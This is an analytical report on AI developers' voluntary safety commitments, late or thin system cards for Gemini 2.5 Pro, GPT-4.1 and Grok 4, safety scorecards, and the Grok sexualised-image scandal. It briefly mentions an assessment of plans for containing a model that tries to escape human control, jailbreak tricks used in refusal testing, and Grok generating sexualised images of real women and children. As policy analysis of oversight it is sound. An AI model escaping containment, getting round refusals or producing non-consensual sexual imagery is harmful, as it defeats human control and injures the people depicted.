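In July 2023 seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The sixth was to publish a report on every significant new public release. Each report would describe the company's safety tests, the model's important limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

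The July wording set no deadline, so a company could argue that a report published a month after release still counted. It also covered only models more powerful than anything already on the market, so a company whose newest model trailed the industry leader had not committed to publishing a report on it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for companies that joined in September, covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

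In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. The UK government announced 16 signatories, this time including xAI. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit and to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks. They could hold back details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. The promises covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, but again set no deadline for reports on individual models.

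### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the 2023 promise covered it. The newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement.

On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that it had still not appeared. Google had also not answered when they asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, or its American counterpart had examined the model.

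Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 16 April 2025, 22 days after the model's release by TIME's count. It was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He thought Google had either not finished its safety tests or decided to hold back the results until the model was available to all its users. Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

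Google's stated policy fits Bankston's second explanation better, though it doesn't rule out the first. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one detailed technical report per model family, after the family became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, also reported that Google wrote technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. The problem with this policy is that Google chooses the label, and it was calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview while offering it widely to American college students.

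Google published a further document on 28 April and a longer report in late June, about three months after the release. Even so, on 29 August 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused it of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they wanted Google to do three things:

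1. define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model;
2. publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for all future releases;
3. name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google thereby answered the question it had avoided in April, although it reportedly gave the institute the model only after releasing it. It accepted none of the three demands in its statement. When Google released its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, it published the model card the same day. The criticism may have contributed to that, as may the transparency law California passed in September.

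### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model in which the company's tests had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

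OpenAI had a reasonable defense in the wording of its promises, since both sets covered only models at or beyond the frontier. It also published a full report with o3 and o4-mini, which came out two days later. Still, the episode shows that a promise limited to the frontier is a poor guide to risk. A model that trails the best can still be better than its predecessor at something dangerous, and a cheap model may get much heavier use than an expensive one.

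OpenAI began publishing scores from its standard safety tests on a web page in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. It did not publish a system card for the model.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a system card. It had never signed the White House commitments, so its only relevant promises were those from Seoul. The most prominent complaints came from researchers at rival companies. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic both criticised the release on X, the social network that xAI itself owned. Marks conceded that other developers' practices had problems too, but said that they at least tested their models and documented the results. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results.

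Researchers at rival companies know better than almost anyone what a developer might be hiding when it doesn't publish a safety report. But they aren't xAI's customers and obviously stand to gain from its embarrassment, so the main thing they could threaten was its reputation among people it might want to hire.

xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. The Future of Life Institute gives the same date for xAI's risk management framework, the document that xAI had promised in Seoul to publish by February and had until then released only as a draft.

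It is hard to say how much either document was due to the critics. EU rules for developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply on 2 August, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models. The company was also facing criticism because an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X the day before the launch. A few months later it faced much heavier pressure over sexualised images.

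### How the signatories scored on their White House promises

The most thorough check on the White House commitments predates all three releases. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and scored the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

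They relied only on what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A zero therefore means that they found no public evidence, and the company may have kept that promise in private. The average score was 53%. The six highest scorers were these:

| Company | All 30 indicators | Public reporting | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 71% | 67% |
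| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 86% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 71% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 86% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 71% | 0% |

Nine of the other companies scored between 37% and 53%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13%.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run. The average score there was 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir, which the study scores inconsistently, gets zero or full marks. Companies may have good reasons not to describe their security publicly, so this figure probably understates what they do. Secrecy is harder to justify in the next-lowest area, rewards for outsiders who report flaws (34%), because a reward scheme is of little use if outsiders don't know about it.

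All 16 companies had published something about their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models, but only five had published safety evaluations.

The scores are not evidence of whether the commitments changed anything. The six companies in the table all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and might have published as much without promising to. A high score also did not guarantee good conduct. Google scored 86% for public reporting at the end of 2024 but released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card less than three months later.

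### Why shaming works best on missing reports

Many of the promises were too vague for anyone to show that a company had broken them. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. They recommend that future promises specify the goal and the evidence needed to show it has been met. OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team was also too vague.

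A missing system card is much easier to establish. The company said it would publish a report on a model, the model is on sale, and there is no report. In the condition d × r × a × L > G, the chance of exposure d is therefore close to 1, and so is the chance that people who follow AI will believe the complaint. The loss L was probably small in all three cases, since there is no sign that customers left any of the companies over a missing card. Pressure could therefore succeed only if G, the gain from not publishing, was smaller still. If the company has already run the tests, not publishing saves a few people some weeks of writing up the results.

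A company gains more from withholding a safety report if the test results are alarming. It also gains much more if it hasn't run the tests, because it would otherwise have to delay the release or admit that the tests weren't done. Shaming therefore works best on companies that ran the tests, found nothing alarming and neglected to publish a report, and their silence is the least dangerous.

The three cases roughly fit this account. Google and xAI could not easily deny that they owed a report, and both eventually published one. OpenAI, which could deny it, did not. However, before Fortune published anything on the subject, Google had told the magazine that a report was coming, so Google may only have been slow to carry out its own plan.

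Shaming also gets harder as more companies lapse, because each has to explain only why it is no worse than its rivals. Google was probably better than most. Nolan and Kahn noted that OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and that experts had criticised Meta's report on Llama 4 as short and lacking in detail. Bankston called this "a race to the bottom".

### What a late report is worth

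People use safety reports to decide whether to adopt a model, and governments and biosecurity experts might use them to prepare for what the model makes possible. Anyone who adopted Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks had no model card to consult. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* observed that outsiders could not know during that time whether Google had tested the model or whether it had dangerous capabilities.

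A late report still has some value when a model runs on its developer's own servers. People may go on using the model for months, and the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it if outside experts find a problem in the report. A late report is much less useful for an open-weight model such as Llama 4, because anyone can download its files and the developer can't recall the copies.

The delays are also a smaller problem than the fact that companies report on themselves. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Transformer also cites an independent analyst who read OpenAI's published biological-risk tests for o1-preview and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk, and who doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

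Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, use the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to distinguish four ways companies can hide risks. They can influence which research gets done, control who sees the results, shape how much people trust the evidence, and avoid acknowledging the risk. Complaints about missing cards are almost entirely about the second. Critics can see that a card is missing, but they will rarely know that the company decided against an expensive test or chose an easy one.

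This pressure might even make reports less informative. Suppose that a missing report brings a week of bad press, a frank report that reveals a worrying result brings a month of it, and a short, reassuring report brings none. A company that cares only about its reputation will publish the short report. Critics can partly counter this by also attacking thin reports, as Bankston did, but judging whether a report is thin takes expertise and leaves more room for dispute than judging whether one is missing.

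The parliamentarians' third demand, for the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests, was probably the most valuable of the three because it would have given readers someone other than Google to ask. Ezell and Bucknall's proposals go further and include moving risk assessments outside the company and limiting the use of confidentiality protections.

### Whether to tie reports to release dates

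Some AI safety researchers think critics are wrong to insist on a safety report on the day of release. They argue that companies rush to launch models, so a report required for launch will be done quickly and badly, and will take safety staff away from more useful work. They also argue that much of the risk arises before release, when a company's own staff use the model or someone might steal it, and that release-day reports encourage people to think unreleased models are harmless. They would prefer a report every quarter, or within about a month of each release, that also covered powerful models in internal use. Until the report arrived, outsiders would rely on the results for the previous model, which is reasonable if progress is gradual and safeguards have some margin.

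The point about internal use seems right, and a release-day report cannot address it. The point about haste is weaker. A requirement has more force at release, when the company most wants something, than a month later, and a company that knows a report is due can start writing it earlier. The alternatives also allow long gaps. If releases are spread evenly through the quarter and reports appear at the end of it, the average wait is about 45 days, slightly longer than xAI took to publish its report on Grok 4. xAI would have missed a one-month limit, though Google would have met it.

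A sensible compromise would be to publish a short list of tests and results on release day, followed by a fuller report on a fixed schedule that includes internal models. Google's policy of brief cards and later technical reports was close to this, but Google published nothing on release day and gave no date beyond "coming soon". Fixed dates would matter a lot for informal sanctions, because without them critics can't show that a report is late.

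Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish their safety protocols from January 2027. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, but most of the technical documentation the law requires goes to regulators rather than to the public.

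## Scorecards that grade AI companies on safety

Anyone can see within a minute that a system card is missing, but it takes hours and some expertise to see that a published one is weak. Few customers, investors or job candidates will spend that time. Scorecard compilers do the reading for them and publish grades that anyone can compare. In the condition d × r × a × L > G, this should mainly raise r, the chance that people with leverage notice a lapse and believe it matters.

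The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. The institute hopes the index will strengthen companies' incentives to behave responsibly. Many large newspapers have covered the index, so if outsiders' grades can discipline frontier developers, the effect should be visible in this case.

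### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute produced the Summer 2026 edition, which came out in July, in four steps.

1. Staff chose nine companies. They started from a public leaderboard of model performance, checked that each company was still investing in frontier models, and made sure to include at least one from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, a French developer, took the European place.

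2. They collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company runs trials to measure how much its model helps people cause harm. Most of this came from public sources, including system cards, safety benchmarks and press reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing policies and the internal use of models.

3. They gave the evidence to seven outside reviewers, six academics and the founder of a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer gave letter grades from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. The scale describes absolute standards, so a company can't earn an A just by being better than its rivals. Within a domain, each reviewer decided how much weight each indicator deserved.

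4. They turned the letters into numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, and so on down to 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains with equal weight.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Best grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on them | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- |
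| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies and handles risks | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, lobbying | B+ |

Because the domains are weighted equally, an indicator tends to count for more in a domain that has fewer of them. If a reviewer also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, one governance indicator would make up 1/24 of the overall grade, one risk-assessment indicator 1/36 and one information-sharing indicator 1/60. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, which would therefore account for an eighth of the grade, while whether the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities would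 account for less than 3%. Reviewers can weight indicators differently within a domain, but they can't change the weights of the domains.

### The grades from 2024 to 2026

The table shows the overall grades since the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). A dash means the edition did not cover the company.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
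|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
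| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The average score of the six companies that appear in every edition rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63 in 2026. The larger rise came between the first two editions, when the institute rebuilt the index. The first edition had 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and the second had 33. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change of method.

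Small changes in score mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03, to 2.28. The institute seems to round down, since 2.28 is much nearer to a C+ (2.3) than to a C (2.0). OpenAI is still listed as a C+ in another passage of the same edition. If one of seven reviewers had graded OpenAI a full letter higher in a single domain, its overall score would have risen by about 0.024, most of that drop. With only three reviewers in that domain, the same change would have added 0.056, and OpenAI would have kept its C+.

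Larger score changes can also reflect changes in the grading. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between summer and winter 2025 and then more than halved, although the Future of Life Institute's main advice to it, to publish a safety framework, stayed the same. For the winter edition, the institute added two reviewers, one of them from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and began giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese AI regulation. It also credited DeepSeek's employees with speaking more openly about frontier risks, but that seems a small change compared with the jump in the score.

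xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to dismiss, because its grades dropped in four of the six domains. In a fifth, current harms, it already had an F in winter 2025, before the scandal over the sexualised images its chatbot Grok produced. That letter could not fall any further. A company at the bottom of a scorecard has little left to lose from the next lapse.

### Whether companies followed the advice

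Since summer 2025, each edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has recommended improvements for every company it grades. The institute described its first list as steps that companies could take with relatively modest effort. Comparing these recommendations with later editions gives a rough test of whether the grades changed what companies did.

| Company | Advice, and when first given | Position in the Summer 2026 edition |
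|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish its whistleblowing policy (Summer 2025) | Published |
| Anthropic | Use quantitative risk thresholds (Winter 2025) | Same advice again |
| OpenAI | Make risk thresholds measurable and enforceable (Winter 2025) | Same advice again |
| OpenAI | Lobby less against state safety laws (Winter 2025) | Told to align its policy positions with its safety commitments |
| Google DeepMind | Publish its whistleblowing policy (Summer 2025) | Some details shared, full policy unpublished |
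| Meta | Answer the institute's survey (Winter 2025) | Answered |
| xAI | Improve its draft safety framework (Summer 2025) | Final version out since August 2025, but thresholds judged "effectively non-binding" |
| xAI | Publish its whistleblowing policy (Summer 2025) | Unpublished |
| Z.ai | Publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul (Summer 2025) | Unpublished |
| Alibaba Cloud | Do better on safety benchmarks (Winter 2025) | Better than reviewers expected |
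| DeepSeek | Publish a safety framework (Summer 2025) | Unpublished |
| All | Publish a concrete plan for controlling human-level AI (Summer 2025) | Reviewers found no credible plan |

The companies mostly acted where they only had to publish something they already had or fill in a form. No company did everything the reviewers wanted on measurable thresholds or independent checks, both of which would limit its freedom to release a model. One would expect this pattern if the loss from a bad grade, L, is small, enough to make a company publish a policy but not enough to make it delay a release.

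Even the easy changes had other causes. The whistleblowing groups began their campaign the same month the Summer 2025 edition came out, and California's law on reporting channels followed in January. xAI had already promised a framework at the Seoul summit. The index may have helped in each case, but there is no way to tell how much.

The survey is a cleaner test, since presumably only the institute cared whether companies filled it in. According to TIME, none of the five Western companies in the first edition commented on their grades when it came out. In winter 2025 the institute praised Anthropic and Google DeepMind for completing the survey, and Meta completed it in 2026, so the grades can get companies to engage with the institute. However, xAI, which had answered in winter 2025, did not answer in 2026. Neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral, so four of the nine companies gave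 the institute nothing beyond what was already public.

The most discouraging evidence concerns human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task related to causing harm by comparing those who use it with those who don't. These trials are slow and expensive, and they bear directly on catastrophic risk. In summer 2025, the first reason the institute gave for Anthropic's lead was that only Anthropic had run such a trial for biological risk. That winter, it noted that Anthropic's latest assessment had none. In 2026 it found that none of the nine companies had run one for the flagship model under review, yet Anthropic kept its C+ and first place throughout.

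After coming last, Mistral said that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. The objection is fair for some indicators, because Mistral releases models that users can download and modify, and a developer can hardly stop users from removing the safeguards on their own computers. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework, which it had promised in Seoul and hadn't produced. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

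### Why other scorecards rank the companies differently

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, grades only what companies have written in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. It uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area.

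A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully its framework covers it. Firm promises earn more than phrases such as "may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two of them did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

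Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54% by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion, using the same weights. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by copying what its rivals had already written, which undercuts the defence that stronger commitments are impractical. Stelling and colleagues caution that their benchmark is aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

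The Future of Life Institute's scorecard puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. They say Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release, whereas Google's uses looser phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute also counts research, system cards and other conduct, where Google DeepMind is stronger.

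Scope can't be the whole explanation, though. The institute's safety-frameworks domain uses SaferAI's list of indicators, and its reviewers still gave Google DeepMind a higher grade than Meta (C against C-). Both companies' frameworks had changed by then, so the two organizations weren't judging quite the same documents. The institute's reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked, and they may have given Google credit for its general record.

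A written framework can also score higher while constraining the company less. xAI got 5% for identifying risks in the SaferAI scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) used in its Summer 2025 edition. After xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version, it got 22% in Stelling and colleagues' paper. They note, however, that the final version dropped specific capability thresholds from the draft, and that Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

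Anthropic's position varies even more from one scorecard to another. In 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in frontier AI, assessed whether five developers had shown a plan for containing a model that tries to escape human control. The plan had to be written in advance and set out whose access the company would withdraw, who could keep working with the model, and when to shut it down entirely. Guidelight also looked at logging and monitoring, whether the company halts a system after repeated violations, and its use of independent auditors.

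OpenAI ranked highest, and Anthropic and Meta lowest, according to Inc. Russia. A Google spokesperson said the assessment did not reflect all of the company's safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether Google had an unpublished containment plan. OpenAI said it had already used its procedure for restricting access, suspending work and shutting a model down. Meta would not say whether it had an internal plan and pointed to its existing system for assessing risk.

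This result is consistent with Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index, because Guidelight asked a narrow question about one kind of emergency, and a company can publish a great deal without covering it. Which company counts as safest depends on what a scorecard measures. A customer who mainly fears a runaway model and a job candidate who mainly cares about whistleblower protection need different scorecards.

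In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index that scores models rather than companies. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes how the index combines five tests. The tests include harmful requests that almost everyone would condemn, such as for help with serious weapons, and harmless requests on the same subjects. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses the harmful requests and how often it answers the harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. The testers also try common tricks for getting round refusals.

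A ranking of models can differ sharply from a ranking of companies, because a developer with no whistleblowing policy and a poor framework can still train a model that refuses reliably. There is some sign of this in the AI Safety Index, where Alibaba Cloud earned a C- for current harms, which includes benchmark results, but a D- overall. Model rankings also depend on testing conditions. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, where a separate filter may block a request before the model answers, but it runs downloadable models without such filters. This is a reasonable way to simulate what a determined attacker would face, but it means that part of any gap between the two kinds of model reflects how companies distribute their models rather than how they train them.

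For a business choosing a supplier, a model score is probably more useful than a company grade, so customers may have more reason to act on model scores. But a model score doesn't cover how the developer handles its unreleased models or what it would do if it found something alarming.

### Objections to the graders

Every company scorecard relies largely on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in scoring safety frameworks, and add that they score whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company with strict but undocumented procedures can therefore score lower than a lax company that documents its procedures well.

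Giving credit for disclosure is usually defended on the grounds that outsiders can't rely on safeguards they can't see. This is mostly right. A company that wants a better grade can publish more, and Google could have answered Guidelight's question about its plan with a yes or a no. But companies can also be penalised for candour. In 2026 only OpenAI told the institute how its external testing related to its internal use of models, disclosing that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then advised OpenAI, and no other company, to evaluate risks before broad internal use, though OpenAI's rivals may well do the same or worse.

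Companies also have legal reasons to be vague. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, thinks a company that breaks very specific public commitments risks being sued for false advertising, Inc. Russia reports. California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1m for each violation of a company's own framework. That gives promises some force, but it also makes precise promises riskier than loose ones. Graders encourage precision by giving loose language lower scores, but they impose no other penalty.

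The weights are a matter of judgement, and different weights would change some of the rankings. If the institute dropped its current-harms domain, xAI and Alibaba Cloud would be about level in 2026 (0.54 and 0.48, based on the published letter grades), instead of Alibaba being clearly ahead. The top two places seem to depend less on the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI took them in the last three editions of the index, in SaferAI's scoring of frameworks and in Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments. These graders share some evidence and outlook, so their results aren't fully independent, but it would be surprising if the choice of weights alone had put the same two companies first each time.

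A more serious worry is that some graders are campaigners. The Future of Life Institute wants governments and companies to slow down. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Tegmark said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The index's indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. If the indicators within each domain were weighted equally, these two together would count for slightly more than whether the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Including the statement is hard to defend, because a company might reject a ban in good faith and still be careful.

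*OpenAI Report Card* is a clearer case of a grader with a settled view. It opens by arguing that nobody should have expected OpenAI to put its mission first. It assesses the company against the October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general that let it restructure. The agreement required OpenAI's nonprofit foundation to appoint, within a year, one more director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The site acknowledges that the appointment met the minimum requirement but suggests that it looked like a public relations move. A less hostile grader could have recorded the same facts as compliance.

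Graders who also campaign can still be right, and readers can check much of their work. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence it gives to reviewers and says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. But it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot test whether the reviewers who campaign mark more harshly than the others. SaferAI is more open about its scoring. It published the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 of its scores, and disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. G42's ranking might mean that SaferAI's advice was good, or that its criteria reward the kind of wording it recommends.

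A grader who wants the whole industry to slow down has a reason to give every company low marks but little reason to favor one over another, so campaign aims should bias the grades more than the ranking. However, the ranking can make a weak leader look good. A company can tell customers and recruits that it ranked first for safety even if it earned a C+ overall and a D+ for controlling highly capable systems. One of the institute's reviewers warned of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

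Absolute standards are the best protection against this, and both the institute and SaferAI use them. SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework at 34%, well short of the benchmark. In 2026 the reviewers advised Anthropic to restore its weakened pause pledge. But Anthropic's overall score moved by only 0.01 between the last two editions, so a reader who looked only at the grade would not have known that anything had changed.

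### Third-party compliance reviews

An outside firm could get past the limits of published evidence by inspecting a company's internal records and checking whether it did what its framework promises. The Future of Life Institute reported in December 2024 that reviewers for the first AI Safety Index had called for outside validation of every company's risk assessments and compliance with its framework.

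Progress since then has been slow. In 2026 the institute credited Anthropic's framework for committing the company to outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures and to external reviews of its risk reports. But one reviewer noted that Anthropic still had no independent audit of its safety evaluations, and another made a similar point about Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks of seven of the 12 companies they studied did not cover even internal audit.

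Compliance reviewers have conflicts of interest too, because the company usually chooses them, pays them and decides how much they may publish. The institute's reviewers raised this problem with existing outside testing, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid their testers. The condition for deterring a lapse applies to the reviewer as well as to the company. Suppose a firm earns $2m a year from a developer, and a harsh report would bring a 50% chance of losing the contract. Softening the report is worth $1m to the firm. If there is a 5% chance that someone finds out, and the firm would then lose $10m of other business, the expected loss is only $0.5m, so a firm that cared only about money would soften the report.

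These odds would improve if a regulator assigned the reviewers and paid them from a levy on all developers, so that no developer could drop a harsh one. It would also help if the developer gave up its veto over publication, except for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Without these changes, readers can still ask who paid for a review. In its 2026 survey, the institute added questions about each outside evaluator's financial, governance and commercial ties to the company.

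A compliance review is limited by the framework it tests against. If a company writes in its framework that it "may consider" a pause, almost any decision complies, and the company can make compliance easier by rewriting the framework. A clean review against a framework that scores 18% on a scorecard might reassure customers more than it should. Readers therefore need both the scorecard, to see how much the company promised, and the review, to see whether it did what it promised.

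## Grok's sexualised images and the pressure on xAI

xAI already had a D on the AI Safety Index when, in the last days of 2025, people began using its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children on an enormous scale. Within two weeks victims, newspapers, campaigners and governments on several continents were pressing the company to stop. Few AI companies have faced so much public condemnation at once, so the case is a useful test of how far condemnation can move a company whose owner does not seem to mind it.

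### How the images spread

In December 2025 xAI owned X, the social network that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had bought in 2022. That month xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to change a stranger's photograph and have the result posted publicly. Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

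The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed about 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. It counted 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000 in total. With so few cases, the sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the group classified every image correctly.

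Both totals need some care. The group counted people in swimwear and did not check whether those pictured had consented, according to Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. According to GDN Online, Australia's online-safety regulator said the child-related examples it had reviewed by mid-January did not meet the country's legal threshold for child sexual abuse material. Even if only a tenth of the newspaper's 1.8 million images were non-consensual, that would be 180,000 in nine days, compared with the 43,000 videos that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held at its peak.

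Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, which drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees. xAI's own safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, and three senior people responsible for safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December.

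The public also had a warning in June 2025, when a post complaining that Grok would undress women in photographs got more than 27 million views. In the condition d × r × a × L > G, the chance of exposure was therefore close to 1 half a year before the scandal, and the company later made the tools easier to use.

### Pressure and response, day by day

Press coverage was heavy throughout January, so the table lists only particular acts. Ofcom is the British communications regulator.

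| Date | Public and campaigners | Governments and courts | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Newspapers report images of minors | French ministers refer Grok to prosecutors | Grok's account says it is fixing its safeguards |
| 5–7 January | Victims protest; a researcher counts 6,700 images an hour | Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain itself | X's reply to Malaysia's regulator relies on users reporting images |
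| 8 January | Reporters ask Apple and Google about the apps | European Commission extends an order to keep Grok records | X limits image-making by Grok's account to paying users |
| 10–12 January | – | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens an investigation | – |
| 14 January | – | California opens an investigation | X says Grok's account will no longer undress real people |
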